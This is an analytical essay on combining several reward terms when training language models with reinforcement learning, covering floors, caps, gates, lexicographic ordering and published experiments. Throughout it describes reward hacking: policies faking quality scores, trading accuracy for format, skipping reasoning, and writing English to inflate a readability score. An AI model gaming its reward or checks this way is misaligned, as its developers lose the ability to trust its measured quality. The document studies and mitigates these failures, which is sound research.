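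The average may also be the wrong measure. An agent that produces perfect but slow work 60 percent of the time and fast but worthless work otherwise averages 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on quality. A gate on each output would give this agent nothing, because its good outputs score zero on speed and its fast ones fail the quality floor. In *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) explain when to judge each outcome and when to judge the average. A patient cares about the outcome of their own treatment, whereas a delivery company cares about its average time and fuel use over many trips. A constraint with a multiplier applies to the average, and in the effort example its weight would keep moving above and below 1. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) try to remove this instability in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM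 Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*.

Floors are not the only way to reach a balanced split. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, use a family of rules for training language models on several kinds of human preference:

R = (α₁r₁^p + … + αₙrₙ^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

At p = 1 this is a weighted sum, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. With p = −1, weights of 0.31 on speed and 0.69 on quality produce the split the designer wants. But the designer would need to know the trade-off between speed and quality to work out those weights, whereas with a floor the designer sets the desired quality directly.

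### Faking at a quarter of the cost

These results assume that the quality score is accurate. Suppose the agent can fake quality with a quarter of the effort that real quality takes. It then reaches a score of 0.6 with 0.15 of its effort and puts the other 0.85 into speed. True quality is zero, but the score still meets the floor, and the agent earns more than twice the 0.4 it would earn honestly.

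A weighted sum does no better. Each unit of effort adds 1 to the reward if spent on speed, w if spent on real quality and 4w if spent on faking, so real quality is never the best choice. If w is above a quarter and the quality score has no upper limit, the agent puts all its effort into faking, leaving none for speed. The floor at least limits the effort spent on faking to 0.15.

Raising the floor makes faking harder to deter. Suppose an audit catches each fake with probability d and cancels its whole reward. With a floor of 0.6, honest work earns a higher expected reward only if 0.85(1 − d) is less than 0.4, so the audit must catch more than 53 percent of fakes. With a floor of 0.9, an honest agent earns 0.1 and an undetected faker earns 0.775, so the audit must catch more than 87 percent.

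### Settling at the floor

Even when faking is impossible, the agent has no reason to exceed the floor. If it raises quality from 0.6 to 0.7, its reward drops from 0.4 to 0.3, so the designer has to set the floor at the quality they want rather than the lowest they would tolerate. Economists have measured similar bunching at thresholds that affect people's pay.

An uncertain check changes where the agent settles. Suppose the quality score equals true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The agent's average reward is then

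(1 − q) × Φ((q − 0.6)/0.1)

where Φ gives the probability that the output passes, from the normal distribution. This has the same shape as a soft gate, so for an agent that maximises average reward, a noisy hard gate and a soft gate are nearly the same thing. The best choice of q is about 0.69, because a margin above the floor makes a pass more likely.

More noise doesn't necessarily widen the margin. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the best choice of quality falls to about 0.48, because extra quality hardly affects the chance of passing. Widening a soft gate has a similar effect. In the formula given earlier, with a floor of 0.6, the agent chooses a quality of 0.68 when T is 0.05 and 0.49 when T is 0.3. A designer who widens a soft gate to make training easier may therefore get quality below the nominal floor.

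### No signal below a hard gate

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group in which every output fails a hard gate. Making passes more common would raise the agent's average reward over all possible outputs, but GRPO can estimate this effect only from the outputs it samples. If each output passes independently with probability p, a group of G outputs contains no pass with probability (1 − p)^G.

| Chance that one output passes | Groups of 8 with no pass | Groups of 64 with no pass |
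|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| 1% | 92% | 53% |
| 5% | 66% | 4% |
| 10% | 43% | 0.1% |

Larger groups help a lot when the pass rate is a few percent, but much less when it is 0.1%. A hard gate is therefore easiest to use on a model that already passes fairly often.

A soft gate with T at 0.05 would give the agent 0.0017 at a quality of 0.3 and 0.0044 at 0.35, where a hard gate would give zero both times. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, even a difference this small can produce advantages of ordinary size, though any noise in the scores gets the same amplification. Another solution is to reward quality itself up to the floor and add speed only once the output reaches it:

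R = q if q < 0.6, and R = 0.6 + s otherwise

The agent can then climb towards the floor, and its best choice is still the 0.4 and 0.6 split.

### Lucky failures

A noisy check also lets some bad outputs through, and a reward for speed can favour them. Suppose 1,000 outputs have true quality q spread evenly from 0 to 1 and speed equal to 1 − q, and the score has the standard error of 0.1 used above. About 400 outputs pass a floor of 0.6, and about 40 of those (10 percent) have a true quality below it. The fastest outputs to pass earn the highest reward, but they also have the lowest true quality. The ten fastest typically all have a true quality below about 0.51 and passed only because of errors in their scores.

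If the error is random each time, training corrects its early mistakes given enough samples. Outputs with a quality of 0.5 pass only 16 percent of the time and earn 0.08 on average, against 0.25 at a quality of 0.69. But if a reward model always overrates a certain confident style by 0.3, an output in that style with a true quality of 0.3 passes every time and earns 0.7, while an accurately scored output at the floor earns 0.4. More training then strengthens the style, and scoring the same outputs again with the same reward model will not reveal the error.

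### What a cap adds

A cap on speed can produce the same split as a floor on quality. Let the reward be min(s, 0.4) + wq, with w between 0 and 1. Each unit of effort adds more reward when spent on speed than on quality until speed reaches 0.4. More speed then adds nothing, so the agent puts the remaining 0.6 of its effort into quality.

As the agent becomes more capable, it puts the extra effort into speed under the floor and into quality under the cap. With two units of effort, the agent with the floor stays at a quality of 0.6 and raises speed to 1.4, while the agent with the cap stays at a speed of 0.4 and raises quality to 1.6. A designer who always values higher quality, but values speed only up to a point, should prefer the cap.

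A cap works this way only if another part of the reward increases with quality. With min(s, 0.4) alone, an agent that has reached the cap has 0.6 of its effort left but gets no further reward for using it. A cap that is too high has little effect. At 0.9, the agent in the example has only 0.1 of its effort left for quality. If all the outputs in a group reach the cap on the only rewarded measure, they get the same reward, so the model learns as little from GRPO as it does when they all fail a gate.

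Faking also defeats the cap. If faking quality takes a quarter of the effort of producing it and w is 0.2, the agent puts 0.4 of its effort into speed and 0.6 into faking. The quality score rises to 2.4, while true quality stays at zero. A second cap, at 0.6 on the quality score, would cut the effort put into faking to 0.15. The remaining 0.45 would then add no reward, even if the agent put it into real quality.

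### Putting objectives in order

Reinforcement learning researchers studied floors long before language models. Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning*, start from Leibniz's ass, a hungry donkey midway between two plates of food. If it walks to one plate, someone may steal the other, so it stays where it is and starves. Their compromise is for the donkey to eat enough to survive while losing as few plates as possible. They compare strategies first on food eaten, counting all amounts above the survival level as equal, and then on plates lost. Without that cut-off, two strategies would rarely tie on food, so the thefts would almost never affect the choice.

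Gábor and colleagues tested the idea on noughts and crosses, with a program whose first aim was to win or draw and whose second was to finish quickly. It learned to play better than a program with only the first aim. However, the single-aim program did about as well once they made it explore more, so the advantage probably came from exploration rather than from the ordering of the aims.

The general method is thresholded lexicographic ordering, which ranks objectives in strict order, so a later objective matters only when the earlier ones tie. As *gTLO* (2022) describes it, the method replaces each score except the last with min(score, threshold). The threshold is a cap on its own objective and a floor for the objectives that follow. In the effort example, with quality first and a threshold of 0.6, a quality of 0.6 with a speed of 0.4 beats a quality of 0.9 with a speed of 0.1, because both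 qualities count as 0.6 and the first option is faster. A quality of 0.5 also beats 0.3 whatever their speeds, so improvements below the floor still count, whereas under a hard gate they would not.

The usual algorithm estimates each action's future total on each objective. It discards actions below the first threshold, then those below the second, and so on. If no remaining action reaches a threshold, it keeps the ones that score highest on that objective. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which gives this procedure for agents that must follow norms, warns that the choice of threshold "may be somewhat arbitrary".

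### Where thresholded methods fail

Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, collect the known failures of this algorithm and add a new one. They credit Vamplew and co-workers with finding that it beats weighted sums when most of the best trade-offs lie where the frontier curves inward, but does badly when rewards for the guarded objective arrive before the end of an episode, because it counts only future rewards. If an agent needs a total of 10 and has already collected 9, the algorithm still favors actions that will bring another 10.

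In the new failure, an agent in a maze has two objectives, first to reach a goal and second to avoid penalty squares. It earns the reward for the first objective only at the goal. Most algorithms discount future rewards, so the goal is worth slightly less with each step away from it. If the threshold equals the full reward, only the final step meets it. Everywhere else, the agent ignores the second objective and heads straight for the goal, even through penalty squares. Without discounting, every action meets the threshold because the agent could still reach the goal later, so it may never go there.

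Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly. Their algorithm improves the most important objective that is still below its threshold, and restricts each step to directions that should not harm more important objectives. In the maze, 4 of 10 training runs found a policy that succeeded at least 90 percent of the time when reaching the goal was the first objective, and 7 of 10 did when avoiding penalties came first. The algorithm does better than the older one, which fails in both settings, but it is unreliable even on such small problems.

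Averaging causes another failure, which Vamplew and colleagues demonstrate with three objectives. The user's utility is twice the first score minus the product of the other two. One action gives either (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1), both worth 9. The algorithm stores their average, (7, −3, −3), which is worth 5, and so ranks this action below a second one that always gives (8, −3, −3), worth 7. At learning rates up to 0.7, all but one trial ended with the worse action. This failure can't arise with a weighted sum, but it can with a floor, because an action's average quality can meet the floor even when many of its outputs fall below it.

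Strict ordering avoids the need for a threshold. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) train agents to maximise the first reward and to use the second only to choose among policies that do so. In the effort example, this would put all the effort into quality and none into speed. They recommend strict ordering for a designer who wants a system to be as safe as possible but doesn't know how safe it can be. They prove that one version of the method converges on the right policy if its tolerance for treating two actions as tied is smaller than the smallest real difference between any two actions. They call this condition "quite strong", because nobody can generally know that difference beforehand.

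Their experiments had mixed results. The simulators measured safety directly, so faking it was not an issue. In a grid with unsafe squares and random pushes, the safest agent earned no reward for reaching the goal. Two other lexicographic agents were moderately safe and earned the most reward of all the constrained methods. In a simulated road junction with dense traffic, every algorithm caused about as many collisions as an agent acting at random. The lexicographic agents still learned to reach their destination more often, which Skalse, Hammond and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. A hard gate on safety would not have rewarded a car for arriving if it had crashed, but it would also have taught the car less about driving.

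## Training experiments that add reward terms together

The theorems show that a policy can score higher on a sum of rewards while scoring lower on one of its terms, but training runs are needed to find out whether this happens. Yuan and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems with an equal-weight sum of accuracy, format and length rewards. One model improved, and the other became much worse at mathematics.

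### A rising reward and falling accuracy

The training set had 10,000 problems, and the policy generated eight responses to each one. A response earned 1 for accuracy if its final answer matched the answer key, and 1 for format if it consisted of a reasoning block followed by an answer block. The length score was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens and fell to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where the program cut responses off.

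The model that became worse was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has about 4 billion parameters and had already been trained to follow instructions. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, its average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973, while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The combined reward for format and length therefore rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to its maximum of 2. Responses became much shorter, and most were soon wrong but well formatted.

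The policy then had few chances to recover, because GRPO learns about accuracy only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. If every response had the same chance of being right, an accuracy of 0.258 would leave 9 percent of groups with no right answer, and an accuracy of 0.090 would leave 47 percent with none. Real problems vary in difficulty, which makes groups with no right answer even more common.

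Yuan and colleagues tested the models on three sets of competition-style problems: MATH-500, AMC and AIME, which is the hardest. The table gives average scores out of 100 and includes an adaptive method that changes the reward weights during training.

| Model and reward | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
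| Qwen3-4B, fixed sum | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, before training | 8.49 | 19.93 | 68.51 | 32.31 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, fixed sum | 15.87 | 97.80 | 97.80 | 70.49 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, adaptive weights | 18.60 | 97.19 | 97.12 | 70.97 |

The fixed sum nearly doubled the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B, and Yuan and colleagues do not explain why. One likely reason is that it was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Only a fifth of its responses had the required format, and many reached the length limit. Learning to finish its responses and give answers in the format the checker requires could raise its measured accuracy without improving its mathematics. The model also had little accuracy to lose, whereas Qwen's accuracy probably depended heavily on long reasoning, which was lost when its responses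 became shorter.

The results by benchmark fit this explanation, but they would also fit a real improvement on easier problems. DeepSeek-Math's accuracy rose from 21 to 36 on MATH-500 and from 3.84 to 11.60 on AMC, but fell from 0.62 to 0 on AIME, where short solutions rarely suffice. Scoring the original model's responses with a checker that ignores format would help distinguish the two explanations.

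The training algorithm also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen on the same equal-weight sum with PPO instead of GRPO, its accuracy ended at 54.34, close to where it started, but its format score reached only 53.47.

### Changing the weights during training

The adaptive method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), still adds the terms together but recalculates their weights as training proceeds. After each batch, the program updates a running average of each term's mean μ and of its variance, whose square root is the spread σ. It also records Δ, the latest change in μ. With the default settings for mathematics, it then computes three factors for each term:

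shortfall = softplus(5 × (average of all the means − μ))

volatility = 1 + σ/μ

progress = softplus(−5 × Δ)

Here softplus(z) = ln(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The program multiplies the three factors and rescales the products so the weights average 1. A term therefore gains weight if it scores below the others, varies a lot relative to its mean, or has stopped improving.

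Suppose the running means are 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for both format and length, roughly as they were after Qwen's collapse, and none of them is changing. If every score is either 0 or 1, the shortfall factor is 2.89 for accuracy and 0.22 for the other two, and the volatility factor is 4.18 for accuracy and 1.25 for the other two. The resulting weights are 2.87 for accuracy and about 0.065 each for format and length. A correct answer that fails on both format and length then receives a reward of 2.87, while a wrong answer that passes on both receives 0.13. Under the fixed sum, they received 1 and 2.

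AMRP has no floor, so it raises the weight on a term that lags behind the others even if that term is already good enough. It would do this for format, for example, if format lagged. A designer can give a preferred term more weight. When Yuan and colleagues favoured accuracy in the ratio 1.5 : 0.75 : 0.75, Qwen reached an accuracy of 60.19.

A fixed sum with that same ratio gave an accuracy of 45.92. At that ratio, a right but untidy answer ties with a wrong but tidy one, so a slightly heavier fixed weight on accuracy would have ranked every right answer above every wrong one. The experiment didn't test such a weight, so it doesn't establish that the weights need to vary.

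Yuan and colleagues give strong evidence that AMRP repairs the damage done by the fixed sum. They tried twelve combinations of settings, and even the worst gave an accuracy of 54.45, about 17 points above the fixed sum. The evidence that AMRP improves on the original model is weaker, because the headline figure of 60.72 came from the best of the twelve combinations and two others finished below the original 55.92.

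Each figure also comes from a single training run, so chance may account for several points of difference. For example, accuracy fell by 3.6 points when Yuan and colleagues removed the progress factor, although that factor barely changes in practice. If a term's running average drops by 0.02 in one step, the factor rises only from 0.69 to 0.74. The AIME test has just 30 distinct problems. The model answered 32 copies of each, but it always chose the most probable next token, so the copies add little independent evidence.

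### Which score should count

On Qwen, the fixed sum has a higher mean of the three scores than AMRP (75.35 to 66.75). But this mean is the training reward on a different scale, so it cannot be used to tell whether the policy hacked that reward. The collapsed model's mean is also 29 points higher than that of the original Qwen model, which solved far more problems.

Format and length still have some value, because software may need the answer in a particular place and long responses cost more to produce. On AIME, only 43 percent of the AMRP model's responses had the correct format. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to harder problems, where the model often reached the token limit before closing the required tags.

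Accuracy should count for most, because a wrong answer is useless even if it meets the format and the limit, while a developer can often fix a right one by reformatting it or raising the limit. The best measure would be the share of responses that pass all three checks. For the fixed sum, that share could be at most 38 percent, because only 38 percent of its responses were right. AMRP's share can't be calculated from the separate averages, since it depends on how many of its right answers also passed the other two checks. But compared with the original Qwen model, AMRP improved all three scores, while the fixed sum improved two and lowered the third by 18 points.

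### Citations and general conversation

The same trade-off appeared in a second task, where models answered questions from retrieved passages and the reward was the sum of a correctness score and a citation score. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long answers, training on the fixed sum raised the citation score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered its correctness score from 21.67 to 14.83. In one response that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model cited a passage containing the correct name, Rob Davies, but wrote about his government department and never gave the name. On the other question set, ASQA, both scores rose.

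With AMRP, Llama's correctness score on ELI5 tripled to 65.33. An automated entailment check produced this score in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to answer better or to write in a way that earns a high score from the check.

In open-ended conversation, one reward model scored all three terms (helpfulness, correctness and coherence), which mostly rose together. The fixed sum raised Qwen's average from 57.91 to 78.92, and AMRP added only another 0.58. A fixed sum seems adequate when the terms rise together this closely, but such terms may also share errors, and the test used the same reward model as the training.

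### Penalties for two known hacks

Designers also add terms to deter particular hacks. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained two 3-billion-parameter models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen, on 1,000 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. The prompt told the model to reason inside one tagged block and put its answer in another. An earlier medical model, Med-RLVR, had learned to evade such instructions by stating the answer in the reasoning block without any reasoning, or by reasoning outside the block. Tarek and Beheshti added a penalty for each:

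R = 1.0 × correctness − 0.5 × answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The correctness term is 1 for a right answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 if both are wrong. A separate model measures how similar the reasoning block is in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", and the answer penalty equals that similarity if it exceeds a threshold. The structure penalty is a fixed amount for writing too many words before the reasoning block.

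With these weights, a model that states the right answer without reasoning still earns 0.6 at a similarity of 0.8, while one that reasons carefully to a wrong answer earns 0. The penalty therefore favours reasoning only when the model can get the answer right either way.

The table shows the share of responses that Tarek and Beheshti counted as hacking, on 200 questions per test.

| Model and test | Before training | Fine-tuned without penalties | Fine-tuned with penalties |
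|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exam questions | 60% | 23% | 5% |
| Qwen, other health questions | 57% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama, exam questions | 3% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama, other health questions | 30% | 32% | 36% |

The penalties greatly reduced hacking in Qwen, and its accuracy on exam questions rose from 34 to 40 percent. Llama's results were much weaker. On exam questions, it hacked in 12 responses with the penalties and 22 without them. On unfamiliar questions, it hacked more with the penalties, and its accuracy fell from 20 to 15 percent. Tarek and Beheshti suggest that the unfamiliar questions required broader knowledge.

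The hacking rate relies on the same two detectors as the penalties. A response with invented reasoning counts as clean if it avoids the stock phrases and a long preamble. Tarek and Beheshti did not test for any other hack and leave the question to future work. In one comparison, the model without penalties broke the structure rule in 13 percent of responses and triggered the answer rule in at most 1 percent, so even the answer penalty had little to correct. The penalised model broke the structure rule 2 percent of the time, which means nearly all of the improvement came from putting text in the right place.

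They also asked fifteen people without clinical training to compare ten pairs of responses. Of the 150 judgements, 74 favoured the penalised Llama model, 25 favoured the original model, and the rest chose both or neither. The survey does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because the original model had received no fine-tuning. Two AI judges, GPT-4o and MedGemma, also rated 50 responses for signs of reward hacking, and their ratings had a correlation of zero.

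### Terms with a wide spread dominate

Under GRPO, a term's influence depends on more than its weight. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that when the program adds the terms first and normalises the total afterwards, the effective weight of term i is

wᵢ × σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the spread (standard deviation) of that term within the group and σ is the spread of the weighted total. Take two unrelated terms with equal weights and spreads of 1 and 5. The total has a spread of √26, or about 5.1, so the effective weights are 0.20 and 0.98. The policy then learns almost entirely from the second term, even if the first matters just as much.

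This may have contributed to Qwen's collapse in mathematics, since accuracy doesn't vary across attempts at a problem that the model always or never solves, while format can vary on any problem.

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained three models of about 3 billion parameters each to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a readability formula whose scores varied more. Trained on this sum, the Llama model learned to raise its readability score by writing in English. In one example, an English sentence scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56, while an actual Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09.

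The readability formula gave the English output a high score it didn't deserve. BLEURT scored the output lower, but the difference of 0.12 was too small to outweigh the gain of 0.59 in the readability score.

Their remedy, also called MO-GRPO, normalises every term separately within the group and then adds the results:

A = (r₁ − mean of r₁)/σ₁ + … + (rₙ − mean of rₙ)/σₙ

Unrelated terms then have equal influence, whatever their original scales. Ichihara and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a language model that played no part in the reward, compare each trained model's translations with those of its original version. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini chose the trained model's translations.

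| Translation task and model | Sum first, then normalise | Normalise each term, then sum |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Sarashina | 66.0% | 76.8% |
| Japanese, Qwen | 53.0% | 88.8% |
| Japanese, Llama | 35.6% | 68.8% |
| Chinese, Qwen | 53.9% | 68.1% |
| Chinese, Llama | 33.2% | 71.7% |

Normalising each reward separately, as MO-GRPO does, did better than the ordinary sum in all five cases. Training with the ordinary sum left Llama worse than before training in both languages. In the Chinese task, 69 percent of Llama's outputs were not in Chinese after this training, compared with 15 percent before training and 6 percent with MO-GRPO.

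Adding a penalty for non-Chinese output also fixed most of the problem. For the model trained on the ordinary sum, the share of such outputs fell to 1.2 percent and the preference rate rose to 71.5 percent, close to the 74.0 percent for MO-GRPO with the same penalty. An added term can work well once a designer knows about a hack and can detect it reliably. Normalising each reward separately helped even without the penalty, but only because BLEURT already gave the hacked outputs a lower score.

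Ichihara and colleagues also prevented the hack by scaling each term by a fixed spread that they had measured in advance. The benefit therefore seems to come from putting the terms on sensible scales. The problem did not occur with a larger Qwen model (7 billion parameters), where the ordinary sum improved readability without reducing translation accuracy.

When reward terms conflict directly, normalising each one separately may keep the policy from changing much. In a test on general instructions, one term was a reward model that tends to score long responses higher, and the other rewarded staying close to a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost unchanged. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when both terms matter, but a developer would have gained little from the training.

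Normalising each reward separately can also exaggerate rare differences. Suppose a group has four right and four wrong answers, and only one response, a right answer, is badly formatted. Accuracy adds +1 to the advantage of each right answer and −1 to that of each wrong one. Format adds +0.38 for the seven well-formatted responses and −2.65 for the badly formatted one. The badly formatted right answer therefore gets −1.65, while the well-formatted wrong answers get −0.62. Adding the rewards before normalising would have scored them equally.

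### Normalising terms in larger experiments

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same separate normalisation, then rescales the advantages across the whole batch so that they don't grow with the number of terms. In a group of two outputs, GRPO gives the better one the same advantage whether it satisfies one more term than the other or two more, whereas GDPO doubles the advantage in the second case.

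The best-replicated experiment comparing GDPO with GRPO trained small Qwen models to call software tools, with one reward for format and another for correct calls. Averaged over five runs, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 32.8 percent with GDPO and 30.2 percent with GRPO, and its share of correctly formatted outputs was 81 percent with GDPO and 76 percent with GRPO. The 3-billion-parameter model gained less from GDPO, 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 points in correct formatting. A simpler fix, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, left the smaller model with no correctly formatted outputs.

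In mathematics, Liu and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was easier to earn, and the policy maximised it within about 100 steps while accuracy dropped. GDPO recovered more of the lost accuracy than GRPO did, but all three models still finished below their starting point on AIME. Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 63.7 percent to 54.6 with GRPO and 56.9 with GDPO, while the share of its responses over the limit fell from 71 percent to 2.5 with GRPO and 0.1 with GDPO. A developer who needs short responses might accept this trade, so the loss is less clearly a hack than Qwen's collapse in the experiment by Yuan and colleagues.

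Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed the share of long responses from a 7-billion-parameter model. The share clearly rose only at 0.25. A hard gate, which gave the length point only to right answers, worked better. With GDPO, it brought AIME accuracy to 57.7 percent, above the original 55.4 percent, while 12 percent of responses exceeded the length limit.

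In a coding experiment by Liu and colleagues, giving programs an extra point for running without errors reliably reduced errors, but the side effects depended on the training algorithm. The original reward covered passing tests and, for programs that passed them all, staying within the length limit. Under GDPO, adding the new term reduced the share of programs with errors on all four benchmarks, for instance from 13.2 to 2.5 percent on CodeContests. The rate of passed tests also fell on all four, by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points. Under GRPO, the rate of passed tests rose on three of the four.

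Yuan and colleagues also tested GDPO in their own mathematics setting. It raised accuracy on Qwen from the fixed sum's 37.53 to 52.54, still below the original 55.92. Combining GDPO with AMRP gave 57.24.

### Model sizes, repeated runs and independent measures

| Experiments | Model size (parameters) | Training runs per result | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 4 to 8 billion | One | Same scores as the reward, on new prompts |
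| Tarek and Beheshti | 3 billion | Not stated | Same detectors as the penalties, plus an answer key |
| Ichihara and colleagues | 3 to 8 billion | Not stated for language models | A separate AI judge |
| Liu and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 billion | Five for tool calls, not stated for the rest | Similar checks to the reward, on new tasks |

Some models trained on equally weighted reward terms gave up accuracy to score higher on an easier term, and rescaling or reweighting the terms recovered much of the loss. Detecting this loss doesn't require an independent measure, because accuracy was one of the reward terms. The size of the effect is less certain, because few results come from repeated runs. None of the models has more than about 8 billion parameters, and a larger model might satisfy every term at once more easily, or might find ways to game the reward that these models could not.

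Faking is much harder to assess from these experiments. If a model learned to fool every term in its reward, a test that reused those terms would show an improvement. Answer keys limit this risk in mathematics, because a model can rarely match the key on new problems without solving them. The risk is greater for citation checkers, reward models and phrase detectors. Only the translation experiments relied mainly on a judge that wasn't part of the reward. That judge was a language model, and Ichihara and colleagues did not check its ratings against those of human readers.

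## Training experiments with gates, vetoes and soft minimums

A weighted sum can reward a policy for giving up accuracy, as it did with Qwen in the experiments by Yuan and colleagues. A gate should prevent this by withholding the other terms until the answer is right. Verma switched from a sum to a gate while developing a search agent, and his handbook describes the failure that prompted the change and the tests that followed. The handbook covers one practitioner's work on small models, and some of the tests are unfinished.

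### A search agent with five reward terms

The agent was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered factual questions with a search tool. Verma first rewarded only correct answers, measured by F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how far the words of an answer overlap with the answer key. The agent often answered from memory, or searched and then ignored what it found. Verma therefore added a reward for grounding (using words that appear in the retrieved passages) and penalties for tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls:

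R = F1 + w₁ × grounding − w₂ × cost − w₃ × redundancy − w₄ × malformed calls

At step 500, the agent's answers matched the key exactly on about 26.8 percent of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 percent. At step 1,302, the outputs grew until they hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit was probably not the cause.

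At step 1,000, the agent made only about one query per question and grounded about 88 percent of its answers, which does not seem to fit Verma's description of an agent that searches a lot to look diligent. Two of the penalties favour a single search, but several of the test sets contain questions that need more than one. The agent may have given up the extra searches that harder questions required.

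Small enough weights on bounded terms would limit how much accuracy the agent could give up for a higher total reward, so Verma's further argument that new weights would only have moved the problem elsewhere is too strong. Verma lists no ablation (an experiment that removes or changes one part of a system) that tests a sum with a heavier weight on F1.

### Testing the gate formula

The new reward put the four added terms behind a gate that depends on F1:

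R = F1 + g × (other terms), where g = F1 × σ(F1)

The gate g is 0 for a wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma concludes that the agent can no longer earn points for good behaviour without being correct, but this is strictly true only when F1 is 0. A half-right answer whose other terms add up to +1 earns 0.81, which is more than the 0.78 earned by a perfect answer whose other terms add up to −0.3.

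The gate also removes penalties, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether the agent searched once or sent ten identical queries and several malformed calls. The agent therefore has no incentive to use the tool properly on questions it never gets even partly right.

Penalties can also push a right answer below a wrong one. If the other terms add up to −1.5, a perfect answer scores 1 − 0.731 × 1.5, or about −0.10, while a wrong answer scores 0. If they add up to −1.2, a perfect answer scores slightly less than a half-right one (0.123 against 0.127). Whether these cases arise depends on the weights and on how large the penalties can become. A designer can rule them out by keeping the sum of the other terms at or above −1, because the reward then always rises with F1.

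Verma's later chapter on multi-step tasks recommends keeping format rewards, safety rewards and penalties for repeated actions outside the gate, so that they apply even when the task fails. Only rewards for qualities such as efficiency go behind the gate. By that rule, the search agent's penalty for malformed calls should have been outside the gate.

Verma prefers a smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. But GRPO doesn't differentiate the reward, so the practical benefit is that partly right answers get different scores.

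### Which ablations were finished

Verma rates the strength of the evidence from each ablation. Clip-Cov, in the third row, limits updates on the tokens most responsible for narrowing the policy's range of outputs.

| Change to the reward or training | Status | Outcome | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 alone | Stopped near step 600 | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls | Strong |
| Sum without a gate | Finished | Survived, but did worse or declined | Strong |
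| Gate without Clip-Cov | Finished | Survived, but accuracy was erratic | Strong |
| Constant gate | Finished | Worst of the first four | Strong |
| No grounding term | Ran out of memory near step 618 | Grounding appears essential | Moderate |
| No cost term | Paused near step 250 | No final result | Weak |
| No redundancy term | Not yet run | None | Pending |

The ungated run, which is the closest test of the gate, did not collapse. Verma therefore concludes that gating improves optimisation but isn't what prevents collapse. The earlier collapse may have been due as much to the lack of Clip-Cov as to the summed reward.

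The collapse with F1 alone is evidence for using several terms. Verma argues that a single term gives no signal once all the outputs in a group score the same on it, while other terms may still differ. Extra terms solve this problem only if they measure different things. Without a penalty for tool calls, the agent also had little reason to stop searching.

These results are less certain than the "strong" ratings suggest, because the ablation table describes outcomes in words, without scores. Verma calculates elsewhere that establishing a 5-point difference between two set-ups takes about 16 training runs of each. Two evaluations of the best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave average scores of 30.8 and 23.1 percent. This unexplained 7.7-point gap is larger than the 6.9-point fall under the original sum.

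The agent's final performance also doesn't show how much the gate contributed. The agent averaged 28.2 percent over six test sets, while Search-R1, a published agent with 3 billion parameters, averaged 33.9 percent but did worse on two of them. Verma reports the same scores on TriviaQA and Natural Questions (61.1 and 33.3 percent) for a run that tested a more accurate description of the search tool, so that description may account for some of the agent's performance.

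Verma also tried normalising each term separately, which had helped in Ichihara and colleagues' translation experiments. None of the four versions beat the gated reward. Verma attributes this to the method giving minor terms as much influence as correctness, and to the terms being too closely related. One version crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this is weaker evidence against the method than four completed runs would be.

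### Gating the rewards for individual steps

A software agent may take dozens of steps before anyone can test its work, so developers often reward the steps as well as the outcome. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of combining these rewards. The agent had to edit a code repository to fix a reported bug and then submit its changes. It earned −2 if it never submitted, −1 if it submitted without changing anything, 0 if its changes failed the tests, and 10 if they passed. It also earned 0.1 for each correctly formatted step and a further reward for calling tools.

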